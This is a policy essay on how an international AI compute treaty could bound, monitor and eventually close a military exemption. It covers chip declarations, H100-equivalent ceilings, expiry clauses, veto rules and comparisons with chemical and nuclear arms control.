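Honest governments face a milder version of the problem. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet biological bomblet and, from commercial parts, a small germ factory, both to study threats. The United States considered this work defensive, but some arms control lawyers thought building a bomblet came too close to developing a weapon.

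### Declared, limited and inspected

| Exempt activity | Must the state declare it? | Is there a fixed limit? | Can inspectors check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine fuel under paragraph 14 | Yes | No | Not while in use, unless an arrangement adds checks |
| Small quantities, old protocol | Mostly no | Yes | No routine right |
| Small quantities, revised protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India's 1974 explosion | No | No | No |
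| Schedule 1 chemicals | Yes, apart from the smallest laboratories | 1 tonne | Yes |
| Unscheduled police chemicals | Riot control agents only | No | Not routinely |
| Biological defence | Voluntary reports | No | No |

A declaration on its own is weak, but it gives inspectors or rivals a claim to check. A limit on the amount has little value if nobody can verify it, as the old protocol showed. Without a limit, inspectors can see a stock and still disagree about how much is reasonable, as they would for biological agents even if the Biological Weapons Convention had inspectors. The permitted tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals is declared, limited and inspected, and nobody has shown publicly that a party used it to build an arsenal, though this is also the easiest case because a protective laboratory needs so little.

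A large military training run would be closer to India's explosion than to submarine fuel, because inspectors can't reliably tell a general model's purpose by examining it. If armies had to declare their exempt sites and stay below a fixed total, as they do with nerve agents, inspectors could at least measure chips and computation. For small runs, a compute agreement should avoid the old protocol's mistake of giving up the right to check who was below the limit. It can free a laboratory with 16 chips from reports and routine visits, but inspectors still need a way to confirm that the laboratory doesn't have 160.

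## Ways to bound a carve-out and close it later

Negotiators who have to accept a military exemption can still limit its size and duration. The MIRI draft has no military exemption, but several of its rules for ordinary sites could be adapted to limit one. The clauses in italics are illustrative.

### Declaring the exempt sites

*Each Party shall declare every exempt facility, its operator, and the number and type of its AI chips, and shall update the declaration every 90 days.*

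This clause makes any undeclared data centre a breach, whatever its chips are doing. A government whose rivals discover a secret site can't reply that it was exempt, and nobody has to prove what the chips trained. Scher and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar effect, because its duty to declare production facilities also rules out production anywhere else.

An army may object that a declared site is an easier target. The objection is reasonable, since Scher and colleagues say that consolidating chips has the advantage of making them easier for other countries to watch and disable. Parties could keep the declarations confidential, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear forces under START I, but the rival that the army fears most would still receive them.

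A declaration may also be incomplete. Under the MIRI draft, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling a challenge inspection, up to 20 times a year. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own bases. A treaty with a military exemption would need to deny the inspected country a vote.

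### A ceiling on exempt chips

*The exempt facilities of a Party shall together hold no more than 8,000 H100-equivalents.*

A ceiling limits how fast an army can train, and so how soon it could pass the cap. At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs

(9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.156 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year

and under a cap of 10^26 FLOP,

10^26 ÷ (1.25 × 10^22) = 8,000

An army with 8,000 exempt H100-equivalents would therefore need a year to reach the cap, even if it used them all to train one model. The exemption would spare the army inspections but give it little chance to exceed the cap quickly.

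The ceiling is proportional to the cap. It would be 80,000 H100-equivalents under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but only 80 under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24. A defence ministry seeking an exemption is unlikely to accept 80, so this tool suits a high cap much better.

The table shows how the answer for 10^26 FLOP changes with the assumptions. In the last two rows, the time is how long the army would need to match a model trained at the cap when the treaty began.

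| What changes | Time needed with 8,000 | Ceiling that restores one year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 year | 8,000 |
| The army trains in FP8, at twice the speed | 6 months | 4,000 |
| New chips are five times as fast, and each counts as one | 73 days | 1,600 |
| An ally contributes its own 8,000 | 6 months | 4,000 each |
| Methods improve threefold a year for two years | 41 days | About 890 |
| Methods improve tenfold a year for two years | 4 days | 80 |

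Counting H100-equivalents instead of physical chips accounts for faster chips but not for faster number formats, so negotiators should calculate the ceiling from the fastest format that developers use for training.

Pooling is harder to prevent, because the army can get around a limit on each site if it can connect its sites. Two allies can likewise get around a limit on each country by training together, so an alliance might need a joint ceiling. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, similarly argued that dividing American chip exports to the Gulf among several companies would reduce the risk, but that a state could still pool the chips for one very large model, so the overall limit matters too.

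An army could also exceed the cap without exceeding the ceiling, by training for longer. In two years, 8,000 H100-equivalents could reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the cap. Companies avoid such long runs partly because they miss improvements in methods that come too late to use, but an army with no product to release might accept that. Keeping a two-year run at the cap would require a ceiling of 4,000 H100-equivalents.

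Algorithmic progress is the most serious difficulty. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year. At that rate, a ceiling of 8,000 would have to fall to 8 within three years to give the same protection. No government is likely to accept a schedule that steep for its army, so a ceiling can delay the risk for a while but cannot make a long exemption safe.

The calculation also assumes that the army trains its model from scratch. If a company had already trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the cap, the army could continue training it and pass the cap in about 37 days. The ceiling therefore needs accompanying rules on what may move in and out of exempt sites.

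### Mixed sites and transfers

*If any part of a site is exempt, every AI chip at the site counts towards the ceiling.*

Suppose a defence ministry leases 2,000 H100-equivalents in a commercial data centre that has 10,000. Inspectors can't easily tell which racks are doing military work, and the operator could switch racks between customers in seconds. Under this clause, all 10,000 would count toward the ministry's ceiling of 8,000, so the ministry would have to move its work to a separate building or accept ordinary inspection.

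The Soviet divisions that joined the navy show why the rule should depend on where the equipment is rather than who is using it. START I also kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites, which made them easier to monitor. But the clause pushes military computing out of shared data centres and into secure bases, and Scher and Thiergart warn that verification could be much more difficult there. A milder rule might let the ministry stay in the commercial building if its chips were in a sealed hall with its own power meter and only a slow connection to the rest of the building.

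*No Party shall release a model, its outputs or its training methods from an exempt facility for use in limited work. A model that enters an exempt facility keeps its FLOP total.*

The ban on releases is meant to stop an army from giving contractors an exempt model to use as a teacher, or publishing its weights. The second sentence deals with the nearly finished civilian model, because the army would have to count the company's 9 × 10^25 FLOP along with its own 10^25. The wording could follow Article VIII of the MIRI draft, which prohibits parties from assisting forbidden research through activities such as funding, hosting, teaching or publishing. Article VIII would cover a company in one country that hired someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

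This ban is probably the weakest of the tools. An engineer who leaves an army laboratory for a company takes what she has learned with her, and inspectors cannot tell from a company's new training method where it came from. They could check for storage devices at the exit and record network traffic, but a single successful copy would be enough to defeat the ban. The ban would deter open commercial use, since a company that sold an exempt model to the public would leave plenty of evidence, but it would do much less to deter quiet use.

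### Expiry dates and capability triggers

*This exemption ends three years after the treaty enters into force unless all Parties agree to renew it.*

Because of the word "unless", the exemption ends on its expiry date if the parties disagree about extending it. If the clause only required the parties to review the exemption after three years, they could meet, disagree and leave it in place. Similarly, the parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty promised to seek an end to nuclear tests, but underground testing remained lawful.

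Three years matches the interval between review conferences in the MIRI draft, but Scher and colleagues think even that interval may prove too long for a field that changes so fast. If methods improved threefold a year, an army with 8,000 H100-equivalents could do after three years what would have taken 216,000 at the start. An expiry date also gives the army a reason to complete its largest runs in the final months, and the treaty would have to specify what happens to the resulting models. Parties may also renew exemptions out of habit, especially if each has come to rely on its own.

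*If a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP passes the agreed tests, the ceiling on exempt chips halves after 30 days.*

A trigger of this kind depends on what models can do rather than on a date. Article XIII of the MIRI draft contains the beginnings of one. The technical body may test models from declared runs, at its own facilities or other monitored sites, and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need revision. A trigger would make that revision automatic. The body would also look for better ways of using old models, since a new prompting method could improve a model without retraining. Countries could receive summaries of the results without getting access to one another's models.

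An army would not hand over its exempt models for testing, so the trigger could rely on civilian models instead. If a company can reach a dangerous ability with 10^25 FLOP, an army with good engineers probably can too. Testing civilian models would miss an army whose methods were ahead of the companies', and the test would come only after somebody had trained the first dangerous model. A party that dislikes the result may also dispute the test, so the parties should agree on the questions and the pass mark before they know who will benefit.

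### Who could block the closure

Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General of the technical body may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The old rule returns after 30 days unless the Executive Council, where each member has a veto, approves the change.

Suppose a new method makes runs of 5 × 10^23 FLOP dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the cap from 10^24 to 10^23. A country planning a run between the two caps could wait a month, veto the extension and begin. The emergency power is useful for pausing runs while governments look at the evidence, but it can't close a gap if the United States or China objects. The draft also does not specify whether a member could use its general veto over the technical body before the 30 days end.

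Exceptions under Article IV are not among the things the Director-General may change urgently. A Council member could presumably veto the withdrawal of an exception, just as it can veto granting one. For example, China could veto an exception for American military navigation software, but if it were granted, the United States could presumably veto its withdrawal.

Amendments take effect once the Council's members agree, and other parties may only recommend changes and attend the review conferences. So a state that benefits from a carve-out could block its closure only if it sits on the Council. If India had an exemption but no seat, it could lose the exemption without having a vote. This makes carve-outs easier to close, but it gives India a good reason to demand a seat or stay out of the treaty.

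Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That is a good argument for their draft, which starts out strict, but in a treaty with a military exemption, the same rule would protect the exemption. An expiry date solves this by requiring consensus to renew the exemption. China could then end an American exemption, and its own, by declining to renew them. Negotiators could go further and let any tightening by the Director-General stand until the Council agreed to reverse it, though governments would probably resist giving one official that much power over their armies.

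A state could also threaten to leave. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its covered chips and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them under supervision. Few small countries could bear that loss. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, and it would be much harder to make the United States or China surrender its chips. Their threats to leave would give them leverage in any negotiation over closing an exemption.

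### Closing a gap in stages

Some gaps are meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one option, that countries declare their largest data centres first. Those above 100,000 H100-equivalents would be due in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller sites later. Scher and colleagues compare this approach to the 1963 nuclear test ban.

A rough calculation shows why they worry that the delay would help states hide chips. On their assumptions of FP8 and 50% utilisation, an undeclared cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in the 40 days before its declaration was due, about 170 times their cap. Satellites would probably find a site that large, but its owner could also use the 40 days to split it into smaller ones.

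Preparation before the treaty takes effect would reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before then, and to use their intelligence services to estimate how much computing power other countries have. Inspectors would go to the major sites on the first day to prevent anyone from removing chips. The sooner inspections begin after the announcement, the less time a staged timetable leaves for removing chips.

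The draft also describes a much slower, six-stage path to the full agreement. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, and give no dates.

| Stage | Main steps | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A joint US–China declaration, a promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and early chip tracking | None |
| 2 | Secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures, and advance notice of large runs | None |
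| 3 | Negotiations on the cap, trials of chip-use checks, and safety commitments | Not yet in force |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect | In force |
| 5 | Research on alignment and on social and economic disruption | In force, with adjustments |
| 6 | Safe development of superintelligence | Replaced by continuing safety measures |

Until stage 4, every training run is in effect outside the limit. But the disclosures in stage 2 would cover the purpose, abilities and hardware of "high-consequence" AI systems and the location and capacity of data centres, without revealing weights or algorithms. If these disclosures included military systems, the parties would have a baseline of exempt sites before they began negotiating the limit.

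### How far the arms control comparison goes

The comparison is most useful for chips, which inspectors can count. Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control is easier when fewer countries have to agree, as in the Cold War, when two superpowers could settle most arms control questions. The United States and China are in a similar position on advanced AI for now.

Reciprocity probably applies to AI agreements too. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations of wartime rules by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Although the study covered only conduct in war, an army that learned of a rival's exempt programme would be under similar pressure to respond.

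The comparison is much weaker for models, because software is easy to copy and an army could keep a hidden copy after its exemption expired. The MIRI draft's withdrawal rules reflect this by concentrating on removing hardware.

Chips also serve many uses. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and conclude that a ban on all military AI is unworkable, though states might ban particular uses. A naval treaty could limit the number of battleships because they were useful only for war, but a compute agreement needs a way to determine what chips are doing. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stand outside a former missile factory and weigh, or in some cases x-ray, the vehicles leaving it. Scher and colleagues note that watching a data centre from outside would give only some clues about its work.

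A compute ceiling has to fall over time to keep the same effect, whereas a limit on bombs can stay the same for decades. The parties must therefore repeatedly agree to lower the limit on their own militaries, which few older treaties required.

Governments know how to inspect businesses, so the large role of private companies is less of an obstacle than it first appears. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law that bound American chemical companies, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. The difficulty is more political, because some companies would lobby hard to keep the exemption open if military contracts were the only lawful way to train a large model.

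### Starting narrow or refusing exceptions

An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an online publication on strategy, argues against seeking limits now. In its view, the great powers probably don't want new arms control after the end of New START, and they are reluctant to restrict AI because they are uncertain how valuable it will be in war. The article recommends confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to share information and avoid misunderstandings. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to add permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks.

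Such measures are easier to agree on because they require little of governments, but they are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its forces that it had promised under one of them, the Vienna Document. War on the Rocks also concedes that the talks can become an end in themselves. Its case for starting small is persuasive as a forecast of what governments will accept, but a hotline adds no limits on training runs.

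Lamberth and Scharre give some support to a narrow binding agreement, since they find that partly successful treaties can still improve stability and reduce suffering. They also find that legal status has little influence on whether an agreement works. States broke binding rules against poison gas in the First World War and have kept some informal agreements. On that view, negotiators should worry less about the legal form of a first agreement than about whether each side can see what the other is doing.

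Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the 2025 book on superintelligence, takes the opposite view in his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He calls for a ceiling on training computation that falls as algorithms improve, with "no exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". He would consider one carve-out, for AI trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but would drop it if it complicated the agreement at all. This is the consistent position if any sufficiently large run could kill everyone, but it would require governments to accept immediately terms that they have so far refused even to discuss.

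MIRI takes a position between these on membership, arguing that a treaty can work even if some countries stay out, though a pause can't remove the risk entirely unless it is worldwide. Members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, watch them and, as a last resort, sabotage their projects. This argument does not extend to a military exemption, because a country outside the treaty would struggle to get chips, whereas an exempt army inside it could buy them lawfully, and the other members would have agreed in advance not to interfere.

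A narrow first agreement is therefore easier to defend if it leaves military runs unlimited for a short time but requires armies to declare their chips from the start. A government that would refuse a limit today may still accept a confidential count of its chips. Without that count, the parties would have no agreed figure to reduce in later talks.
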